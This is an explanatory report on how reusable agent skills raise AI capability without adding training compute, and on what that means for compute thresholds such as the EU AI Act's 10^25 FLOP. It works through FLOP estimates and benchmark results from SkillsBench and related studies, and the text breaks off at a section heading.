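# Training-compute thresholds and AI capability added by reusable skills

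## What compute thresholds and agent skills are

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law singles out an AI model for supervision. Several AI laws set one. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it gives the model's developer extra duties.

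AI agents are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. They can become more capable after training, for example through skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with short programs and reference documents, that an agent opens while it works. Adding a skill doesn't change the model or the amount of compute used to train it.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI used roughly 6.8 × 10^24 operations to train GLM-5, the version before GLM 5.1. That is about two thirds of the European threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very probably exceeds that threshold, since *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, reports that GPT-4, several generations older, already did. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.1 and GPT-5.5 on the same 87 professional tasks in the same agent software. Without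 skills, GLM 5.1 completed 32.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 51.5%. With skills, GLM 5.1 completed 58.4%, more than GPT-5.5 did without them.

Skills made a larger difference on some individual tasks. Li and colleagues tested 18 pairings of a model with agent software, giving each three attempts at analysing hedge funds' activities from their filings with the US securities regulator. Without skills, all 54 attempts failed, including GPT-5.5's. With a skill that explained where to find the filings, how to read them and how to compare one quarter with the next, 37 succeeded. On a programming task about caching, skills raised passes from 1 in 54 to 51 in 54, so at least 17 of the 18 pairings, including ones with weak models, passed at least once. The conditions favoured skills, because reviewers had rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the skills came from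 the best quarter of those in circulation.

### Training, FLOP and the 6ND estimate

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. To predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text, a computer does a series of multiplications and additions with these weights. Training begins with more or less random weights. The computer runs the model on some text, measures how wrong the prediction was, works out which small change to each weight would have made it less wrong, and applies those changes. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

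Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need under twelve days.

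Outsiders can estimate the total from two numbers that developers often publish:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Tracing the error back through the network takes about twice as many, or another 4.

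Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which routes each token through only a small part of the weights. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. Zhipu AI's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens, so training compute is about 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) = 6.8 × 10^24 operations. The estimate applies to GLM 5.1 only if that version kept the same base model, which seems likely given its version number.

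The Chinese company DeepSeek comes closer to the European threshold. Its largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and it was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The estimate is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. (Counting all the parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26, more than thirty times too much.) The legal total could still fall on either side of the threshold, because the formula leaves out some of the arithmetic and covers only pre-training, the long first phase on general text. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding and merged them into one, and work of that kind also counts towards the EU total.

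Other models are well below the threshold. DeepSeek's later and smaller model activates at most 16 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It would have to pre-train on more than 100 trillion tokens, three times as many as its predecessor used, before 6ND reached 10^25. In November 2026, it ranked first among models using skills in Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), a separate run of the same benchmark. It scored 69.8%, compared with 61.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

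### Why lawmakers chose compute

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 set the first working threshold at 10^26 FLOP. President Trump later revoked the order. The EU adopted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2024. Both thresholds were meant to catch the models most likely to have dangerous abilities, including abilities that nobody had noticed yet, and had to work for models that did not yet exist.

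Compute suited this purpose because models' abilities had grown with it. Researchers had found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's error on text it had never seen fell as training compute grew, along with data and parameters. Practical abilities follow the same trend less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then accuracy jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Jumps like that gave regulators a reason to look closely at any unusually large model, regardless of what smaller versions could do.

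Developers also know a model's training compute in advance, because it follows from the model size and amount of data they choose before training starts. Testers can't measure what a model can do until it has been built, and they may disagree about the method and the result. Cloud companies also have records of compute use after training, since they already bill customers by the chip-hour.

Training the largest models is also expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million, and outside estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra range from $70 million to $290 million. A compute threshold set at that scale applies to a few companies that can afford safety testing, while universities and small firms remain far below it. Staying under the threshold is also unattractive for a leading developer, because training with less compute produces a weaker model,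 other things being equal.

AI capability can also improve without more training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling training compute every nine months would, and that improvements made after training can be equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. It therefore recommends using a compute threshold as a first filter, examining models above it more closely, and updating it regularly. Small models trained on biological or chemical data were a known gap from the start, and the 2023 order set a separate threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

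### The model and the system around it

A training-compute threshold covers the computation used to train the base model, meaning the weights before anything is added. People use the model through a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs the commands it writes, returns the results, and finds and loads skills. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenHands, which is open source and works with models from many companies. The deployed system consists of the base model, harness, tools, skills and the amount of computation it may use on a task. O'Reilly, the technical publisher, likens the model to a processor, the harness to an operating system and the skill to an application.

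The same model can score differently in different agent harnesses, with or without skills. Without skills, GPT-5.5 completed 51.5% of Li and colleagues' tasks in OpenHands and 46.8% in Codex. With the same skills in both harnesses, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. Training compute cannot explain either gap, because each model's total is the same in both harnesses.

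### Inside a skill

Every skill has a file named SKILL.md, a text document in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. The *Flood Detection Guide* on Playbooks, an online directory of skills, is a small example at about 3.6 kilobytes, or some 600 words. It opens with a short header that gives the skill's name, a description and a licence. The description begins "Detect flood events by comparing water levels to thresholds" and then lists when to use the skill, such as when counting flood days or grading a flood's severity. The guide itself follows the header, divided by headings and written as a hydrologist might write for a new colleague.

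This skill consists of that one file. Others add a folder of scripts (small, ready-to-run programs), a folder of reference documents, and templates or tables of data. Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing other skills, has Python scripts and reference files beside its SKILL.md. With scripts, the model doesn't have to write the same code again, which it might get wrong. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that the skills for the caching and hedge-fund tasks both supplied a working script with tested default settings. A weaker skill might only have described the method.

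A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness loads a skill in stages. Agent Skills, the format's specification, defines three. At the start of a session, the harness gives the model only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill. If the user then asks which days a river flooded, the model matches the question to the flood-detection skill's description and requests its SKILL.md file. The harness loads the whole file, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. Scripts and reference documents remain on disk until the instructions require them. If the model calls a script, the harness runs it and returns the output. A hundred installed skills take up about 10,000 tokens at the start, whereas loading every SKILL.md file at the maximum recommended length would take 500,000.

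The match in the middle stage is not guaranteed. In Li and colleagues' trials, GPT-5.5 in Codex opened a skill supplied for the task in 99.2% of attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model they tested, did so in 46.4%.

### How skills differ from prompts, retrieval, tools and fine-tuning

Skills, like prompts, reach the model as text, and the two are not sharply distinct. But a prompt usually belongs to one conversation and includes no files. A skill is stored with a label describing when the model should open it, and it can be used for thousands of different tasks of the same kind.

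Document retrieval, in which software searches a collection and pastes relevant passages into the model's context, mostly supplies facts. For example, it might return a river's flood stage, while the flood skill explains how to use that number. Li and colleagues admit that the distinction is not always clear in real documents, since an answer on a programming forum often mixes fact with procedure.

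A tool is a single operation with a fixed form of input and output, such as a web search or a command that writes a file. Skills use tools, and add the order of the steps and the judgement about when to take them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, put this into a definition with four parts:

S = (C, π, T, R)

C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that picks the next action from the agent's observations so far, T is the test for when to stop, and R is the interface, including a name, through which an agent or another skill can call it. In a SKILL.md package, the header supplies C and most of R. The instructions and scripts supply π and usually T, though the format has no separate field for T. Without C, an agent has a procedure but cannot tell when to use it. Whatever called the skill also needs T to determine when to carry on.

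Unlike the other methods, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A developer collects examples, trains the model further on them to get a new version, and has to repeat the process when the next base model arrives. That training uses FLOP that a regulator could in principle add to the total. A skill is only files, so its owner can edit it in a text editor and move it to another company's model, provided the harness can read the format.

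### Where skills came from and how far they have spread

Psychologists and AI researchers were writing about stored procedures decades before language models. The direct predecessor of today's skills is Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft. One part of the system proposed increasingly hard tasks, and when the agent succeeded at a new one, its solution became a candidate for a library of code it could reuse. Similar libraries for web browsing and software work followed in 2025, and in October of that year Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, built around the SKILL.md file. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers, up to the end of May 2026, on skill libraries that change over time. Two dated from 2023 and 103 from 2026. The papers used "skill" to mean at least six different things, including small sets of extra trained weights, which belong with fine-tuning.

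The number of public skills grew quickly in 2026. Li and colleagues counted 37,000 in January and 2,014,000 later that year, with 33,692 new ones on 7 April alone. The larger figure includes repeats, because they removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, and a published skill may have no users. Most public skills are small. Of the 767,430 that the researchers could download, 60% were a single file, and the median skill's entire folder came to about 1,800 tokens. The average public skill scored 6.2 on a quality scale of 0 to 12, compared with 10.1 for the skills in the benchmark.

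## The compute cost of making and using a skill

Writing or reading a skill requires running a model, which takes computation. For almost any skill, that computation is a tiny fraction of what the developer used to train the model.

### Operations per token

Only two of the six operations in the training formula, 6ND, go into making predictions. A model in use makes predictions without adjusting its weights, so its compute is about

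F = 2NT

N is again the number of active parameters, and T is the number of tokens the model reads or writes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives the same estimate of 2N per token.

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, about twice as many as the largest DeepSeek-V4 model uses. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little below the European threshold of 10^25.

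Suppose an agent running on this model practises a type of work and builds a skill library from what it learns. It makes 1,000 attempts and uses a million tokens on each, a billion in all. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, this takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.002% of the training compute. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need a little over two days for the practice and 285 years for the training. The model is 10^24 FLOP short of the threshold, so closing the gap would take 5,000 such libraries, even if the law counted the compute used to build them.

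The percentage does not depend on the model's size, because N cancels when 2NT is divided by 6ND, leaving T/3D. Practice therefore uses a third as much compute as training only when the agent has processed as many tokens as the model was trained on, here 15 trillion. At a million tokens per attempt, that would be 15 million attempts. One third is also the share at which EU guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider. The percentage is higher if a large model writes skills for a small one. If the small model had 10 billion active parameters and the same training data, the library above would take compute equal to 0.02% of the small model's training compute.

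Measurement error in the training total is far larger than either figure. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), an estimate of training compute may be off by up to 30%. For the example model, 30% is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for 13,500 skill libraries.

Using a finished skill takes even less compute. Loading a 3,000-token skill once takes 2 × 10^11 × 3,000 = 6 × 10^14 FLOP, or about 0.6 seconds of work for that chip. Most public skills are shorter. The agent's million-token attempt at a task uses 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so reading the skill adds 0.3% to the compute for the attempt.

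### Three ways to write a skill

A person can write a skill from experience. This takes no model computation at all, however much the skill improves the agent's work.

A model can also write a skill in one pass, before trying the task. *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to produce starting skills for its experiments. The model received a description of the task, the criteria for success and four general principles for avoiding errors. It then wrote a single document with a procedure, conditions for use and a list of pitfalls. The example model uses 2 × 10^15 FLOP if it reads and writes 10,000 tokens in the process. Skills written this way often fail to help, for reasons covered with the evidence on performance.

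The method that uses the most compute is to let the agent repeatedly attempt tasks, check the results and revise its skills. Most of that compute goes into the attempts, and very little into writing the skills.

### How agents revise their own skills

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, built a system that improves a whole library in this way while the model's weights stay fixed. It repeats four steps:

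1. For each practice task, SELM picks three skills from the library and the agent attempts the task with them. It ranks the candidates by a score that gives 40% weight to how well the skill matches the task and 60% to the skill's "utility", a running record of how tasks went when the agent used it.

2. A scoring program marks the attempt, giving partial credit for unfinished work. SELM then updates the utility of each skill used: the new value is 0.6 times the old one plus 0.4 times the average mark. A skill with a utility of 0.5 whose latest tasks all earned full marks would rise to 0.7.

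3. SELM selects up to 50 attempts that went much better or worse than the skills' records predicted. A model reads them, grouped by type of task, and looks for patterns of success and failure. It then proposes up to five new skills and three edits, and votes existing skills up or down.

4. The agent tries the changed library on a separate set of tasks. SELM stores the changes only if the score improves. It retires skills that have very low utility or too many votes against them, and blocks their names from returning. The library can hold at most 30 skills.

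The resulting skills can look ordinary. One skill from a spreadsheet library has five short lines about date ranges, including advice to use the NETWORKDAYS function to leave out weekends and to test the formula on sample data.

The test in the last step uses extra computation, but the method depends on it. SELM reached 56.5% accuracy with Claude Opus 4.6 on spreadsheet tasks. When Hu and colleagues removed the test, accuracy fell to 42.5%, below the 44.3% the model scored without any skills, evidently because edits that sounded reasonable had made the library worse.

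*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) focuses on finding mistakes in skills the agent already has. Each skill has a description of its purpose, a procedure, a version number and a checklist that a program can compare with the agent's recorded actions. A model may propose a new skill if the agent fails a task, or a correction to an existing skill if the checklist and the result disagree.

Two corrections came from a simulated household in which the agent moves objects around. One skill told the agent to keep count of the objects it had to collect. Its checklist passed an attempt in which the agent had brought only one of the two required objects, so Skill-V changed the checklist to count distinct objects. Another skill warned against going in circles, and its checklist treated two identical actions in a row as a loop. A successful attempt contained such a pair, so the new version counts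 only three in a row as a loop.

Before accepting a correction, Skill-V applies the old and new checklists to stored attempts and compares how well each predicts success. The new checklist must do at least as well on three measures of error. This replay takes little compute because the program only matches patterns in old records and the agent doesn't repeat the tasks. At the end of training, the library had about 200 entries.

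Ma and colleagues also trained the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model that used the library, so Skill-V isn't purely a case of improvement without training. To separate the two effects, they fixed the trained weights and changed only the skills. The agent completed 78.6% of the household tasks without skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the revised one. The weight training used little compute. Even if every prompt and response had been as long as the settings allowed, 150 training steps on the household tasks would have taken less than 10^21 FLOP.

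Other systems arrange the steps differently. In his survey of changing skill libraries, Li lists ten operations these systems perform, including merging two skills, splitting one, and turning several specific skills into a more general one.

### What developers of these methods spent

Several papers report how many tokens their methods used. *SkillGen* (2026) reports an average of 5.6 million tokens to construct a skill for one model and one benchmark, ranging from 2.2 million to 10.2 million. *CausalEvo* (2026) reports using 2.2 million tokens to produce a 180-word skill for health tasks.

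*SkillAdam* (2026) reports using 74.0 million tokens on four sets of planning tasks, compared with 226.6 million for a rival method, SkillOpt. SkillOpt used only 5.0 million in the CausalEvo comparison. A method's token use can therefore vary 46-fold between experiments, depending on how long the tasks are and how many times the agent attempts them.

Tan and colleagues' method, SkillPlumber, uses more compute because it investigates every failure in detail. A model labels each instruction in the skill according to whether the agent followed it, ignored it or never needed it. Another agent works out what went wrong and edits the skill, and a fresh agent tries again, for up to five rounds. With GPT-5.5, SkillPlumber used 1.25 billion tokens across three benchmarks, with between 215 million and 518 million on each, and turned 53 of 117 failed tasks into passes. The billion tokens in the worked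 example are therefore close to what one research group used for a thorough set of experiments.

The table converts these figures into FLOP as if the example model, with 100 billion active parameters, had done the work.

| Work done | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of example model's training compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *CausalEvo*, one training run | 2.2 million | 4.4 × 10^17 | 0.000005% |
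| *SkillGen*, average skill | 5.6 million | 1.1 × 10^18 | 0.00001% |
| *SkillAdam*, four sets of planning tasks | 74 million | 1.5 × 10^19 | 0.0002% |
| SkillOpt, same planning tasks | 227 million | 4.5 × 10^19 | 0.0005% |
| Tan and colleagues, most expensive benchmark | 518 million | 1.0 × 10^20 | 0.001% |
| Worked example | 1 billion | 2.0 × 10^20 | 0.002% |

OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its recent models, so outsiders can't calculate how many operations those models use per token, but prices give a rough idea. A complete run of *SkillGrad* (2026), with ten rounds of revision by GPT-5.4, cost about $6.40. The cost rose with each round, from about $0.35 to $0.85, because the model had to read a growing skill and record of past errors.

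*COBRA-Skills* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. Agents read far more than they write, and in the SkillAdam experiments only about 2% of tokens were written. At that ratio, the billion tokens in the worked example would cost about $5,500, compared with more than $100 million for training GPT-4.

### Where the estimate is rough

The 2N estimate leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to those before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. Erben and colleagues checked the equivalent simplification for the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which mostly used texts of about 8,000 tokens. The simple formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They recommend the detailed method if training moves mainly to texts of more than 100,000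 tokens, which agents can easily reach when they work.

Attention could add a lot of compute to the worked example. A conventional model with 100 billion parameters might have 80 layers and use 10,000 numbers to represent each token in a layer. Attention then takes about 4 × 80 × 10,000 = 3.2 million operations for each earlier token, so after 62,500 tokens it takes as much compute as the rest of the model. If every million-token attempt were one unbroken text, attention would raise the total ninefold, to 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. That is still only 0.02% of the training compute, and it would take about 560 libraries to close the gap to the threshold.

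Caching, by contrast, lowers the estimate. An agent calls its model many times during a task, and each call includes the conversation so far. Providers can keep the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, which saves most of the work of processing it again. But their usage reports still count this text as input tokens, as *Skill Blocks* (2026) points out. In SkillPlumber, 87% of the input to the agents that diagnosed failures and revised skills came from the cache. If the same share of the whole billion tokens in the example were cached, the model would process only 130 million of them afresh, and the compute, before counting attention, would fall to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

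Caching also saves compute when an agent uses a skill, because the skill's text usually stays in the conversation after loading. Over 50 calls, a 3,000-token skill adds 150,000 tokens to the usage report. Processing all of them would take 3 × 10^16 FLOP without a cache. A cache lets the model process the skill only once, although attention to its text still adds about 5% to the compute for each later token in the conventional design above.

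### When a skill makes the agent work longer

A skill can change how much work the agent does, and this usually matters more than the tokens needed to read the skill. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) measured Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a task that involved detecting delays in a message queue. The agent used 421,000 tokens without a skill and 521,000 with a handwritten one. With a skill that a model had revised from experience, it used 195,000, and the cost was $0.15, compared with $0.33 without a skill.

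Skills reduce token use for some models and tasks and increase it for others. In one set of tests in *Learning by Doing* (2026), skills reduced token use in five of eight model settings, by 4.0% to 18.6%, but raised it by 53.2% in the worst case. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, tokens per successful attempt rose in seven of nine settings. The harness added an index of all 62 skills to each call, which probably explains part of the increase, though the experiment didn't test the index separately.

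Revising a skill can also increase the compute needed to use it. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), the agent read about 1.23 times as many tokens with one optimised skill as with the starting version. The ratio was almost the same whether the harness loaded the skill at the start or on request.

These differences add up with use. If a skill makes the million-token task 50% longer, each use takes another 10^17 FLOP. After 2,000 uses, the extra compute exceeds what was used to make the whole library, but it would take 90 million uses to equal the training compute.

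Some instructions add much more work. A skill might tell the agent to produce 100 complete solutions and keep the best one. Each task would then take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^17, and 50,000 tasks would use 10^24 FLOP, equal to the gap between the example model and the European threshold. None of this is training compute. Part of the improvement would come from the extra test-time compute, which testers need to account for when they compare systems.

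Li and colleagues found that some skills made results worse by prescribing a more elaborate method than the task needed. They propose that the header of each SKILL.md file list the skill's expected token use, the tasks it suits, and a simpler fallback method.

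## How much skills improve performance

A skill requires so little compute that its importance for a compute threshold depends on how much it improves performance. The most detailed measurements come from SkillsBench, in which Li and colleagues gave agents the same tasks with and without expert-written skills. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. In other experiments, gains were smaller when agents had to find a suitable skill in a large collection, and scores sometimes fell when the skill did not fit the task.

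### The SkillsBench experiment

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight professional fields. Reviewers chose the tasks from 400 submissions by 142 contributors. Each task has a written instruction, data files, a sealed software environment and a program that checks the result. An attempt passes only if it satisfies every check. Contributors estimated that a specialist working without AI would need one to four hours for 53 tasks and more than four hours for another 28.

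Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted every task three times without skills and three times with them, making 9,396 attempts in total. In the attempts with skills, the skill files were in the agent's environment but the instruction didn't mention them, so the agent had to notice that they were useful. Skills weren't allowed to contain a task's answer, its file names or the exact commands that would solve it.

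All 18 combinations improved, by 16.6 percentage points on average. The smallest gain was 4.1 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the largest was 25.7, for GLM 5.1. A model that already passes half the tasks has less room to improve than one that passes a fifth, so the researchers also calculated a normalised gain:

g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

For GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness, skills removed about a third of failures, calculated as (0.673 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.326. The average across the 18 combinations was about a quarter.

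The table shows eight of the 15 models that ran in OpenHands.

| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.4% | 54.0% | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 50.1% | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.5% | 44.7% | 17.2 |
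| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

### Skills and the gap between models

GLM 5.1 with skills scored 6.9 points higher than GPT-5.5 without them. GPT-5.5 led by 8.9 points when both models had skills, down from 18.8 when neither did.

The size of these differences is uncertain. If the 261 attempts behind each score were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 8.5 points for GLM 5.1's lead and nearly 12 points for the change in the gap. Both margins are rough because the attempts all use the same 87 tasks. GLM 5.1's own improvement of 25.7 points is much larger than its margin of error.

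Skills also raised average pass rates across larger groups of models. In OpenHands, the average for the six models from Chinese companies rose from 28% to 49%, and the average for the nine American models rose from 35% to 47%. The American group includes small, cheap models such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so these averages don't compare the two countries' best systems. The gains do show that several models with low scores had much of the ability they needed but lacked the procedure.

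The weakest model gained the least from skills, so weaker models don't always benefit more. Even when the weakest model opened a supplied skill, it passed only 29.8% of the time.

### Gains by field

Skills raised the average in every field, though by very different amounts.

| Field | Gain (points) | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
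| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that models have already learned more about programming and mathematics in training than about other fields, which leaves less for a skill to add in those two. A skill helped greatly in one flood-risk task, where agents had to estimate how often a river would reach a given level. Without skills, agents improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with a skill that named the method US government hydrologists use, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution,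 and showed how to calculate it.

The cybersecurity figure matters most for regulators worried about misuse, but it rests on only seven tasks, and Li and colleagues say it should be treated as descriptive. The score on an intrusion-detection task rose from 0% to 81.5%, and if that task is one of the seven, as its subject suggests, it alone accounts for 11.6 of the 18.9 points. Detecting intruders is also defensive work, so the result is weak evidence about whether skills would help an attacker.

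Gains varied widely across the 87 tasks. The ten tasks with the largest gains improved by 67 points on average and accounted for nearly half of the total improvement. The other 77 gained about 10 points on average, though 13 of them got worse, by at most 7.4 points.

Gains were smaller on tasks with more skills or the longest documentation. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained 0.7. These comparisons are between different tasks, so the harder ones may have been given more documentation.

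### Why the average may be too high

Task selection pushed the average up. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and contributors had to confirm that their task was much easier with skills. The benchmark therefore measures how much skills help on tasks where a good skill is known to exist, but not how common such tasks are in ordinary work.

The skills also fitted the tasks closely. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, give the example of a task to find which days a set of US rivers flooded. One of its three skills explains how to download water levels from the right government service, another gives the address of the official flood thresholds, and the last has code for counting flood days. Liu and colleagues say that together these almost spell out the solution, and they do leave the agent little to work out on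 this task. Li and colleagues' rules allow such skills because they can be reused for other rivers and dates.

Liu and colleagues then made the conditions more realistic in stages. They collected 34,198 public skills and retested 84 SkillsBench tasks. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 fell at every stage:

| Skills available to Claude Opus 4.6 | Tasks passed |
|---|---:|
| Matching skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
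| Matching skills, with the agent deciding what to load | 51.2% |
| Matching skills mixed with unhelpful ones | 43.5% |
| Search of the whole collection, including the matching skills | 40.1% |
| Search of the collection without the matching skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Loading the matching skills raised the agent's score by 20 points. The gain fell to 3 points when the agent had to search the other public skills instead. In that setting, two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored slightly lower than they did without any skills.

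Public skills can still help if the agent adapts them. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks not designed around skills. The agent searched the collection, explored each task and rewrote the skills it found to suit that task. Its pass rate rose from 57.7% to 65.5%, though some of that improvement may come from the extra time it spent exploring.

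*RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) turned material made by people for other people into a skill library, then tested four models on 80 tasks in each of several fields. With the library, the average score rose from 45.0% to 56.8%, and scores improved in all 28 pairings of a model and a field. Running the models in Claude Code or Codex without the library raised the average to about 50%, so a better harness alone could deliver nearly half of the gain.

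Skills add text to what the model reads, but in SkillsBench, Li and colleagues did not compare them with the same amount of irrelevant text or ordinary reference documents. Length seems unlikely to explain much of the improvement, since the longest documentation helped least, but without that comparison the benchmark can't show which parts of a skill improve performance.

### Finding the right skill in a large library

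An agent with hundreds of skills has to pick the right one from short descriptions, and early experiments suggested that this would limit how large a skill library could usefully become. The problem doesn't arise for someone who installs a single skill for a single job.

In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Xiaoxiao Li (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills. The models chose the right skill more than 95% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Most of the errors came from skills that resembled one another. Accuracy was 100% with 20 clearly different skills, but fell by 18 to 30 percentage points when half of them were replaced with near-duplicates, such as "compute average" beside "calculate sum".

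The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* reports milder figures for the same study, with 92% accuracy at 64 skills and 64% at 256. Both sets of figures come from a model choosing from one long list, and the GPT-4o models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to the limits of current agents. Sorting skills into categories also helped, because the model could choose a category first and then a skill within it.

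Later experiments focused more on how the harness delivers skills. *EconSkills* (2026) tested web agents on 360 tasks involving live economic data, with a library of 50 skills. Agents completed 28.1% of the tasks without skills and 11.4% with the text of the whole library loaded. When the harness retrieved five skills for each task, they completed 28.3%, about the same as without skills.

The average stayed flat because a small gain offset a small loss. On the 150 tasks for which the library had a matching skill, success rose from 44.0% to 48.0%. On the 210 without a match, it fell from 16.7% to 14.3%. Both differences are too small to be certain of, but irrelevant skills appear to lower performance.

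Good retrieval can limit token use as skill libraries grow. In *Graph-of-Skills* (2026), loading every skill raised token use from 1.93 million to 5.84 million as the library grew from 500 skills to 2,000. A system that followed links between skills that depend on each other stayed below 1.4 million. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, that system scored 31.0%, compared with 25.0% for loading every skill and 19.3% for a simpler search based on similar wording. The simpler search's low score suggests that finding one relevant skill isn't enough if the agent misses another skill that the first depends on.

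Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, plan to directly measure how much performance is lost when an agent has to search for skills. They will run each task without skills, with skills picked by a person, and with a library that the agent must search. They call hand-picked skills an upper bound because a person has already decided which knowledge is relevant. The design covers 11 recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in each of four harnesses, with the agent's memory of earlier work switched on and off. So far the benchmark has four tasks, in materials science and biology, and no published results.

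### Skills that models write for themselves

A skill library would take far less work to build if models could write good skills without help. Li and colleagues tested this by having a model write skills for a task it had not attempted, then do the task with them in a new session. Scores were lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

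The content of the skills was only partly to blame. Li and colleagues read through some of the attempts and found that in 10 of 12 that used Codex or Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the new skills. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the time needed for the task itself. When agents did follow a self-written skill, they could inherit its mistakes. One skill wrongly insisted that a 3D scan was measured in millimetres, and the agent ran its script without question and reported a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. (The benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept the millimetre reading too.)

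The loss from self-written skills has also changed between versions of the benchmark. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier version in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points, while expert-written skills raised them by 16.2, close to the current figure. The finding that expert-written skills help is therefore more stable than the estimate of how much self-written skills hurt.

Models do much better when they can test a skill and revise it. In Tan and colleagues' experiments on SkillsBench, first drafts of skills made little difference. GPT-5.5 solved 35 of the 87 tasks with them and 39 without. It solved 59 after up to five rounds of revision. Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved 54 with revised skills, up from 34 and 30 with their first drafts.

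Some of the improvement from revision came from having more attempts. When Tan and colleagues ran the unrevised drafts five more times, the three models solved 48, 44 and 45 tasks at least once. That leaves 9 to 11 tasks per model that were solved only with revision. The agents also revised each skill on the same task they were then scored on, with feedback from a program on whether they had passed. The results show that models can learn to do a particular task this way, but not that the skill would help with other tasks.

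### Reuse in new settings

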